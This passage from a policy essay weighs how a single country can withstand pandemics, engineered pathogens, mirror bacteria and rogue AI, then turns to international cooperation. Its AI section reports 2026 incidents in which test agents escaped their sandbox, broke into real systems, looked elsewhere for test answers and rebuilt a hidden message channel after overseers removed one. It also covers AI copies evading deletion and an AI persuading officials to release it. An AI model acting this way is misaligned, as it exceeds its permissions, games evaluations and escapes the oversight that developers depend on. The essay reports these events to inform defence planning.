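| Five times the deaths of A | Stops | 23.9 | −5.3 |
| Scenario B | Stops | 82.9 | 53.7 |

If cargo keeps moving, closure is worthwhile even in a fairly mild pandemic, since a 50-week closure would only have to save 0.15% of the population to break even. If all trade stops, the break-even point, interpolated from the results in the table, is about 0.8% of the population saved for a 12-week closure and 1.5% for 26 weeks. A safe way to unload ships without letting their crews ashore is therefore very valuable. The estimated losses from stopping trade may be too high, though, because exporters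 can leave trees growing and store milk powder until the ports reopen.

Closure can also fail. A 26-week closure loses NZ$3.7 billion if it only delays Scenario A and reduces cases by 10%, but gains NZ$9.3 billion if it succeeds and tourists return gradually afterwards. On those figures, it is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 28%.

The group then repeated the exercise with the New Zealand Treasury's cost-benefit tool. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2017) presented the results in *Modelling the Potential Costs & Benefits of Protecting an Island Nation*, and the group published them in 2018. The tool includes tax revenue and productivity, and discounts future benefits at 6% a year instead of 3%. A successful 26-week closure with cargo still moving was worth NZ$7.9 billion in Scenario A and NZ$144 billion in Scenario B.

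These figures count benefits over 50 years. Over ten years, the gain in Scenario A shrinks to about NZ$1 billion, and over five years it becomes a loss of NZ$2.9 billion, because much of the benefit lies in the later lives of people who would otherwise have died. A government that planned only one or two elections ahead would therefore leave the border open in that scenario. In Scenario B, closure is worth NZ$44.9 billion even over five years.

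In *Border closure for island nations?*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2020) reviewed lists of dangerous diseases and possible bioweapons to find which might justify complete border closure. They identified four: a new influenza about as severe as that of 1918 or worse, smallpox, an unknown natural disease that spreads between people through the air, and an engineered disease. Each could spread easily, kill a large share of the people it infects, and be difficult to contain. They set no numerical thresholds for closure but urged health officials to work them out in advance.

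COVID-19 soon showed how hard it is to decide without them. As Boyd and colleagues finished the article, the new virus seemed to kill about 1% of known patients, and they thought full closure was probably not justified. But if 40% of New Zealanders had caught it and 1% of those had died, 0.4% of the population would have died, well above the 0.15% at which a 50-week closure was worthwhile in the 2017 model. By the time the article appeared in April 2020, New Zealand had already closed its border to most travellers.

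Others doubted that closing borders would work at all. Hogan and Krieble (2020), in *New Zealand's pandemic response*, advised the country in February 2020 not to rely on travel bans. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* later found no significant fall in the growth of cases in island countries after they closed their borders. However, cases on those islands were already rising before the closures, so the finding is less relevant to an island that the virus has not yet reached.

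These studies are better guides to a natural pandemic than to an attack. They assume that the disease has not yet reached the country and, in the main cases, that closing the border for 26 weeks is long enough. New Zealand's border restrictions for COVID-19 lasted about two years, and an outbreak with no vaccine could last much longer. The law may also need changing, as Wilson and colleagues questioned in 2017 whether New Zealand's rules for declaring an epidemic covered a pathogen that was not on the official list.

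### Defences a country can build alone

A country also needs defences that work when the disease is already in the country and nobody knows what it is. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) begins its chapter on detection with the failures of disease monitoring during COVID-19.

Testing sewage can reveal an infection before anyone falls ill. In 2013 routine monitoring found poliovirus in sewage in southern Israel. Nobody was paralysed, because nearly everyone had received an injected vaccine that prevents the disease but does not fully stop the virus spreading in the gut. Health workers also gave around a million children an oral vaccine, and the virus disappeared. However, Israel knew which virus to look for and already had a vaccine against it.

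To find an unknown pathogen in sewage, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything new or growing. This takes a lot of sequencing, because nearly all the material comes from harmless bacteria. Suppose that when 1% of a city has recently been infected, one genetic fragment in ten million comes from the new virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would then read about 100 from the virus. At 0.01% infected, it would read about one and probably miss it. In a city of a million people, 1% is 10,000 infections, far too many for contact tracers to work through quickly. Sewage monitoring is therefore most useful against a disease that spreads unnoticed for months, because it would otherwise be found even later.

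Testing travellers gives earlier warning of diseases that start abroad. In late 2021 an American programme that swabbed volunteers at airports found one version of Omicron about six weeks before anyone else in the United States reported it. Officials would sequence a pathogen's genome to find out whether it was engineered, and vaccine makers need that genome too.

**Respirators** protect essential workers against almost any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. A reusable rubber respirator with replaceable filters costs roughly US$30–50 and keeps for years in storage. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-face model cuts the number of particles the wearer inhales at least tenfold, and a full-face model at least fiftyfold. Suppose a worker would otherwise have a 90% chance of infection during an outbreak, and each inhaled particle has the same small,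 independent chance of causing it. A tenfold cut then lowers the worker's chance to 21%, and a fiftyfold cut to 4.5%. Equipping a million New Zealanders at US$50 each would cost less than US$10 per resident.

Respirators have performed less well in hospital trials. A large American trial published in 2019 found no significant difference in influenza between staff given disposable respirators and staff given ordinary medical masks. But both groups wore them only near patients and could have caught influenza elsewhere. In a trial in Beijing, about 7% of staff who wore respirators throughout their shifts developed a respiratory illness, compared with 17% of those in medical masks. So workers would need respirators they can bear to wear all day, as well as regular fit tests and practice.

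Cleaner indoor air protects people even when they aren't wearing masks. If ventilation and filters replace or clean the air in a room six times an hour instead of once, the amount of airborne virus falls by up to five sixths. If half of all infections came from shared air in buildings that a government can improve, this would cut an $R$ of 1.5 to about 0.9, enough to end an outbreak, but an $R$ of 6 only to 3.5. In a comparison of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during COVID-19, those with mechanical ventilation had at least 74% fewer infections among students. However, only about 300 classrooms had such ventilation, and they may have differed in other ways. A trial of air filters in the bedrooms of Australian aged-care residents found no clear benefit overall, perhaps because residents also mixed elsewhere. Portable filters cost a few hundred dollars per classroom, much less than rebuilding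 a ventilation system.

Germicidal light can clean air faster than fans. Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling kill microbes as air circulates past them. During a 1941 measles epidemic in Philadelphia, about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with these lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials were disappointing, apparently because children also infected one another outside the classroom. Newer far-UVC lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin and eyes, so they can shine on occupied parts of a room. In a room-sized test chamber, they removed 98% of airborne bacteria within minutes. Researchers don't yet know how much far-UVC reduces infections in ordinary buildings, and the lamps produce some ozone, so rooms need ventilation.

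Making vaccines domestically shortens a country's wait for them, but the wait could still last months. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the genome, and testing and manufacturing took most of the next 11 months. The 100 Days Mission, an international goal, is to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days. A disease that doubles every three days could double more than 30 times in that period, so a country would still have to hold $R$ down with other measures while it waited. Moderna has opened a factory in Melbourne that can make up to 100 million mRNA doses a year, several times Australia's population, under a ten-year deal reportedly worth about A$2 billion. New Zealand and Taiwan both had to wait for foreign deliveries in 2021, whereas a country with its own factory could supply itself first. The factory would still need enzymes, lipids and sterile plastic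 bags, many of which come from abroad, so it should keep a stockpile of them.

### Screening DNA orders

All of these defences protect the country that pays for them, whatever its neighbours do. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, also depends on suppliers in other countries. Researchers buy made-to-order DNA, and many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is cheap and catches careless or accidental orders anywhere. But if suppliers with 95% of the market screen their orders, a determined attacker can look for a supplier in the other 5%.

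A government can require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders and its own laboratories to buy only from suppliers that do. That makes an attack from within the country harder, but it doesn't stop a laboratory abroad from buying from a supplier that isn't required to screen. Customs officers can't reliably keep unscreened DNA out of the country, because a useful amount fits in an ordinary envelope. Safeguards on AI models have the same weakness, since an attacker can switch to a model without them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends building resilience but warns against using it to excuse risks that governments could have prevented at the source.

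### Mirror bacteria

Prevention may be the only defence against mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

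In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they would probably miss many mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not control them either. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants while multiplying in soil and water. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror life themselves. The group thought it was at least a decade away and would require major investment, but that estimate predates the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

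The danger is uncertain because mirror bacteria could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, so they might grow slowly or starve outside a laboratory. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that some ordinary bacteria can live on these alone.

If mirror bacteria established themselves, a country would fail all five conditions except perhaps early warning. Wind, water, birds and insects would carry them across any border. Nobody could quarantine a river or clear the bacteria from the soil, so it would never become safe to go outside. People might survive for a time in buildings with filtered air, and some antibiotics would probably still work, but farmers could not protect whole crops and herds in the same way.

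Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerges that the bacteria would be safe. They saw no need to stop research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs. A government can ban the creation of mirror bacteria in its own laboratories, but the ban protects its people only if laboratories everywhere else stop too.

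## Defending one country against an AI system outside human control

Like mirror bacteria, an AI system that nobody can control could threaten every country, no matter where it was made. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. A rogue AI is a system that operates this way.

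### How a rogue AI differs from an attacker's tool

A person or a government is behind an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered pandemic. Police can arrest the person, and other states can threaten the government. A rogue AI has no territory or career that anyone could threaten, and people may not know what it is trying to do. Vermeer thinks attempts to deter or persuade a rogue AI could still matter, but he leaves them out of his analysis.

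A rogue AI could also copy itself to any country with enough suitable computers. Large models need servers with specialised chips, so they can run in far fewer places than a computer worm can, but removing every copy could be just as hard. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would miss about ten on average, and any of those could start copying itself again. To have a 50% chance of finding all 1,000, they would need a 99.93% chance of finding each one.

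A rogue AI could also adapt to its opponents. NotPetya did only what it was programmed to do, and a biological virus changes by random mutation. A capable AI system might notice that defenders had deleted one copy, work out how they had found it, and change the others.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Agents stuck on very difficult test questions looked for the answers elsewhere.

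The agents also found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work separately. OpenAI removed this channel in early July without realising how important it was, and the agents had built another by 8 July. The company uncovered the full incident only after an alert on 19 July, more than two months after the first message. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

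The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

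The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident a few days later. It found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's researchers weren't sure when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

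AISI's rate was 8%, and Anthropic's was about one run in 23,500. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two organisations set up their tests, so neither figure is a good guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Breaking into a computer system is also much easier than staying there for months while people try to remove the intruder. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. One of its models tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. This is only one case, but a system that can't pay for a phone number would also struggle to rent its own servers.

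The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. But METR believed they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company using them, according to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*.

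That assessment is about nine months old. If the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete has kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI gives, it has nearly quadrupled since then, so the finding may not hold for the newest models.

### Why a ban at home leaves the threat in place

A government could forbid its own companies to build dangerous AI systems. Suppose ten countries are building them, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of a system that then spreads worldwide. The chance of this happening in at least one country in a given year is 18%. If one country stops building them, the chance falls only to 17%. A ban would achieve more in a country that accounted for half of the danger, provided the work didn't move abroad.

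*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) looks for ways to halt AI development globally. The paper warns that powerful models could become impossible to control once they have spread, and that regulation after release would have to be much more invasive. A national ban that is too broad may also weaken a country's defences, because defenders use advanced AI to find flaws in their own software.

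Stopping a project in another country is harder still. Under one proposal, two rival powers would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter one another. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither side could credibly make this threat. Without nuclear weapons, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and their intelligence about each other's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. Most countries have far less military power than either rival.

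Barnett and colleagues also describe a halt to the production of new AI chips, which they think one country might impose alone as a last resort. Only a country with strong control over chip-making could try this, and existing chips would keep running. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty instead in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

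### Three measures the United States might take alone

Vermeer considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened human life on a large scale. He finds three drastic measures with global reach that the country might carry out quickly and without help.

One option is to set off nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an **electromagnetic pulse**, which causes sudden high voltages in electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse can produce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without setting off the warheads.

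Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. The pulses would also wreck power grids and communications that people needed to fight the AI, and the AI might restore itself from backups.

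A **global internet shutdown** would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes between networks | Nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably foreign | The AI might set up other routes |
| Shut down the domain-name system | The 12 operators of its 13 root servers, nine of them American | Stored copies keep working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
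| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 cables | Satellites and private links would remain |

Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. This might slow a rogue AI's spread considerably. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days over a satellite link a thousandth as fast. But short messages between existing copies would still get through almost at once. A shutdown also wouldn't remove those copies, so people would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

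The remaining option is to use **specialised AI tools** against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue system and delete it. The hunter could openly use whole data centres, while its target might have to gather computing power from many hacked machines. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and then people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they remain highly speculative.

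He concludes that acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably not enough. Governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and above all prevent one.

Vermeer's analysis is less discouraging about protecting one country than about rescuing the world, because he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data centre. A country defending only its own territory would rely mainly on these measures. It could also close its international gateways, as Iran did, but that wouldn't remove copies of the AI system already inside the country.

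### Finding out who is responsible

A government might not realise at first that it was dealing with a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials, played the American president's senior security advisers.

Each two-hour session began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

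The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could start a war with a country whose help it needed.

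Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The participants suggested strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems, and a private channel to China set up in advance. They disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy potentially dangerous machines, since some could be needed for the recovery.

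Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but this is weak evidence about a real outbreak because RAND had written the scenario so that the agents were already everywhere. The finding about attribution is more useful because it doesn't depend on how powerful the AI is. Participants thought the American government might need AI companies' help to analyse the agents. A country without such companies would probably have to ask a foreign one, while many other governments were asking too.

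### Whether stronger defences could hold

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they suggest that reliable defences might be possible even against a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), because it would still have to obey the laws of mathematics and physics.

Their clearest example is a cipher called a one-time pad. The sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. Every possible message of that length then matches the coded text equally well, so no eavesdropper, however clever, can recover the original.

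Vermeer and Heitzenrater would add further layers of defence, such as storing keys offline and shielding equipment so that it leaks no radio signals. They don't expect any layer to be perfect, but each would take the AI time and computing power to get past and give people another chance to notice it.

Critics reply that most of these safeguards have already failed against humans. Stuxnet crossed an air gap at Natanz, and a shielded room or an unbreakable cipher is useless if someone inside gives away the key. In informal experiments more than a decade ago, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a person into releasing it, and often succeeded.

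Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve anything dangerous. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each of five officials, it has only a 0.03% chance of persuading all five. But if it can try 1,000 sites with five officials each, its chance of succeeding at one or more is 27%. If its chance of persuading each official were 50%, it would almost certainly succeed somewhere. These figures assume that the officials decide independently and that nobody raises the alarm. An argument that fooled one official might well fool the others, but a single report could stop the whole attempt.

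One-time pad encryption would be mathematically secure against any AI, but a country can't run its hospitals and water supply on it. Almost everything people use depends on ordinary software and on staff who make mistakes. Strict safeguards seem most promising for a few critical places, such as nuclear command systems and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

### Capability and speed

How well a country could defend itself depends mainly on how capable the AI is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of lost control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The incidents of summer 2026 were at the mild end, because the developers and testers could still stop their agents once they knew what was happening.

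The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI as to infections. Suppose defenders find and delete each copy after five days on average. If each copy makes a new one every ten days, it makes an average of 0.5 new copies before deletion, and 100 copies lead to a total of about 200, including the original 100, before none are left. If each makes a new one every two days, the average is 2.5, and the number of copies keeps growing. A more capable AI would probably copy itself faster and stay hidden longer.

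A country acting alone might contain an AI system with limited abilities. If the AI could run only on large servers, officials could list the data centres that have them, watch for unexplained use and cut the power where necessary. New copies might keep arriving from abroad, so officials would have to keep doing this, much as New Zealand repeatedly stamped out COVID-19. But a far more capable AI could probably find unknown security flaws and persuade or pay people to help it. It might also need much less hardware. If it could run on home computers, a list of data centres would be of little use, and the government would have to monitor millions of private machines.

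The speed of progress matters because defences take years to build. If task lengths kept growing at the pace AISI estimated, they would increase about 34-fold in the two years that a hospital might need to replace its old control systems. Nobody knows whether that pace will continue. If progress is slow, engineers can test their defences against each new generation of models and repair what fails, but if a system improves greatly within weeks, the country will have only the defences it has already built. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly concludes from several of the institute's projects that governments need to develop their tools and plans long before a crisis.

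## How much the cooperation of other countries matters

How long a country has to build its defences depends partly on developers and governments elsewhere. If they hold back a dangerous capability for a year, every country has another year to prepare. Some kinds of protection need every country's help, while others need only one country to act.

### Three ways that efforts combine

A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, and sometimes only the largest. Barrett's book *Why cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in the same way. The table takes its examples from Resources' *why we need to focus on global public goods* and uses hypothetical contributions of 2, 5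 and 9 units of effort from three countries.

| What sets the result | Example | Result | Result if the largest contributor doubles its effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | 2 | 2 |
| The sum of efforts | Limiting climate change | 16 | 25 |
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | 9 | 18 |

Smallpox could have spread again from any country that failed to contain it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and according to Resources, the same eradication campaign probably could not succeed today.

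Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and by more under the best-effort rule. If each person maintains a stretch of a sea wall, for example, anyone who neglects theirs gets flooded, so they can't leave the work to their neighbours. But this incentive works only if everyone wants the wall and can afford it. A developer that doesn't believe its AI is dangerous has no such reason to be careful.

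Preventing an AI catastrophe and screening DNA orders both look like weakest-link problems. Writing a software patch is closer to a single-best-effort problem, since every country can use the result. Installing the patch or filling fuel tanks mainly benefits the country that does it, so a government can go ahead whatever other countries do.

### If 15 of 20 developers stop

Suppose 20 developers are building dangerous AI systems, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

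$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

If 15 of them stop, the chance falls to $1-0.99^{5}$, or 4.9%. Partial cooperation therefore removes nearly three quarters of the yearly danger. But the five developers that ignore the agreement still have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, compared with 87% if all 20 continue.

The calculation assumes that the developers' failures are independent. But developers use similar methods and copy one another, so they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either all 20 fail in a given year or none do. The yearly chance of at least one failure is then only 1%, and it stays at 1% if 15 of them stop.

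Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the other 19 have a 0.5% chance each. The total is again 18%. If 15 of the careful developers stop, it falls only to 12%, but if just the reckless one stops, it falls to 9%. This matters because careful developers are more likely to sign an agreement.

An agreement can also push work towards those who stay outside it, as Resources warns about polluting industries. In the example with equal risks, the remaining five developers would each have to become about four times as dangerous to cancel the whole benefit. The agreement would therefore still help if some staff and customers moved to them, though it would help less.

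### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

The length of the adaptation buffer depends on how quickly a new capability becomes cheap enough for attackers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a dangerous capability follows that trend and initially costs $1 million to use, it will cost about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two.

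An attacker who can spend $B$ on something that now costs $C$ has to wait

$$T=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln 13}$$

years. Someone with $10,000 would wait nearly 22 months for the $1 million capability. The formula has the same form as the one for a closed border, and the result is similarly disappointing. A measure that makes the capability ten times as expensive delays the attacker by only 11 months.

The real buffer could be longer, because Epoch AI's figure describes the cost of using models, and a company can refuse to sell a dangerous capability at any price. It could also be shorter, because a thief who copies a model ends the buffer at once. On cyber tasks, the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best restricted ones.

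In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can forecast it earlier so that defenders start sooner. Forecasting doesn't require secrecy, and any country with good researchers can help.

### The case for putting resilience first

The main argument for concentrating on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is that AI systems are getting cheaper to build. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government that wants to control dangerous systems has to watch smaller and smaller groups, and eventually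 individuals.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments to do more to limit the harm a capability causes once people have it. They divide the measures into avoidance, defence and remedies. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms company's staff into giving away its designs. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that buyers can't trust the stolen designs.

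Toner thinks governments may be able to limit the most advanced AI projects, because they need enormous data centres. She doesn't think governments can permanently keep people from getting AI with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

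In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI models depend on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough makes training much cheaper, the restrictions fail all at once, and a country that relied on them has little other protection. Better security in hospitals, power companies and laboratories doesn't fail all at once. They also point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws faster than unaided people. Anyone could use these tools, but they mainly helped defenders.

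A country also has a selfish reason to build resilience. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could help a country overtake the one that develops advanced AI first. In his example, the runner-up gets the technology later but loses 5% less to accidents, misuse and disruption.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings two countries benefits worth 100 a year each, but does damage worth 97 a year to the leader and about 92 to the runner-up. The leader gains 3 a year and the runner-up nearly 8. Even if the runner-up starts five years late, its total gain passes the leader's just over eight years after the leader began. But if the leader's damage is only 20 a year and the runner-up's is again 5% lower, catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI does little damage, so his argument is mainly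 about a future in which serious accidents are common.

Resilience can't deal with every threat. No country could protect its soil from mirror bacteria, and Toner says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. She is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years. Even for slower threats, governments have done too little so far. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the need to coordinate many agencies, companies and local authorities, which is much harder than giving orders to a handful of AI companies.

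### The case for limiting who can build dangerous AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for much stricter control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines physicists discovering how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, the world would have about 8,000 potential attackers, and no amount of resilience would protect its cities. Bostrom suggests that some future invention may be this dangerous. Civilisation could then survive only if governments could stop almost anyone from using it, which might require constant surveillance of everybody.

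Surveillance on that scale would give whoever ran it enormous power, perhaps permanently, and Bostrom acknowledges this danger. It would also need nearly every government's cooperation, so it can't help a country whose problem is that other governments won't cooperate. Bostrom does explain why resilience might not be enough, but nobody knows whether any AI capability will be as hard to defend against as his imaginary bomb.

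*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival powers threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, an approach that needs less trust. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, it also recommends that governments track advanced chips, protect models from theft and have developers build in safeguards.

An advantage of this plan is that rivals don't have to like or believe each other. But a RAND researcher argues that the threats may not be credible, and tracking chips also has limits. Toner thinks export controls can reduce the number of countries or companies able to build a world-class data centre, but can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement. Under the plan, most countries' safety would depend on the judgement of two or three great powers.

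Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in a treaty proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a formal agreement led by the United States and China. Members would limit how much computing power developers can use for training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The research ban matters because a limit on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. If training became six times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer within the limit could match what once took 36 times as much computing power.

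Inspectors can count chips in a data centre far more easily than they can check what a small group of researchers is working on. Governments also don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, according to the proposal itself. Still, the treaty would address the danger that resilience handles worst, an AI system that nobody can control. If most of the danger comes from developers in two countries, an agreement between those two would reduce it more than a declaration by 100 others.

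Limits and resilience can also work together, and most supporters of resilience accept some limits. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and Toner favours short delays. In the example with 20 equally dangerous developers, defences that stop half of all catastrophes cut the yearly risk from 18% to 9.5%. If 15 of the developers also stop, the risk falls to 2.5%.

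### Coalitions of willing states

A smaller group of countries can act without waiting for everyone else. Its members can warn one another about incidents, share the cost of fixing common software, and set rules for companies that want to sell AI in their markets. How much this reduces the danger depends on who joins. A group without any major AI developers can do little to prevent a catastrophe unless it controls something that developers need, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them.

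The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty. Resources notes that the United States never joined, China joined without having to cut its emissions, and Canada exceeded its limit by more than 30%.

A coalition on AI could similarly restrict sales of chips and cloud computing to countries outside it. But people can copy an AI model almost for free, while a company that made ozone-destroying chemicals had to keep running a factory and shipping goods. Trade restrictions would therefore affect the building of new systems much more than the spread of existing ones.

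### Countries that cannot afford resilience

Switzerland can pay for months of fuel, and New Zealand could house thousands of travellers in quarantine hotels, but a poor country may have few security engineers, unreliable electricity and hospitals that are already short of staff. It can download a software patch for free but still needs someone to install it. Bernardi and colleagues include capable institutions among the conditions for successful adaptation, and a government can't build those as quickly as it can buy masks.

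A company that releases a powerful model because American and European defences are ready may still expose people elsewhere to harm, which weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. In Jackson's worst scenario, countries that make little use of AI suffer from other countries' accidents and gain almost nothing in return.

Rich countries have some reason to help poorer ones. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979, and foreign donors paid about a third. Rich countries soon saved more than they had spent, because they could stop vaccinating their own people. Helping a poor country to detect new diseases would protect donors in a similar way. Strengthening its power grid would do much less for donors, so they probably won't pay for that out of self-interest alone.

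### International agreements in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

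The shared alerts may be the most useful part of the agreement for a small country. They could give it earlier warning, and they would help even if few other countries participated. The agreement does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because it doesn't require any developer to stop anything.

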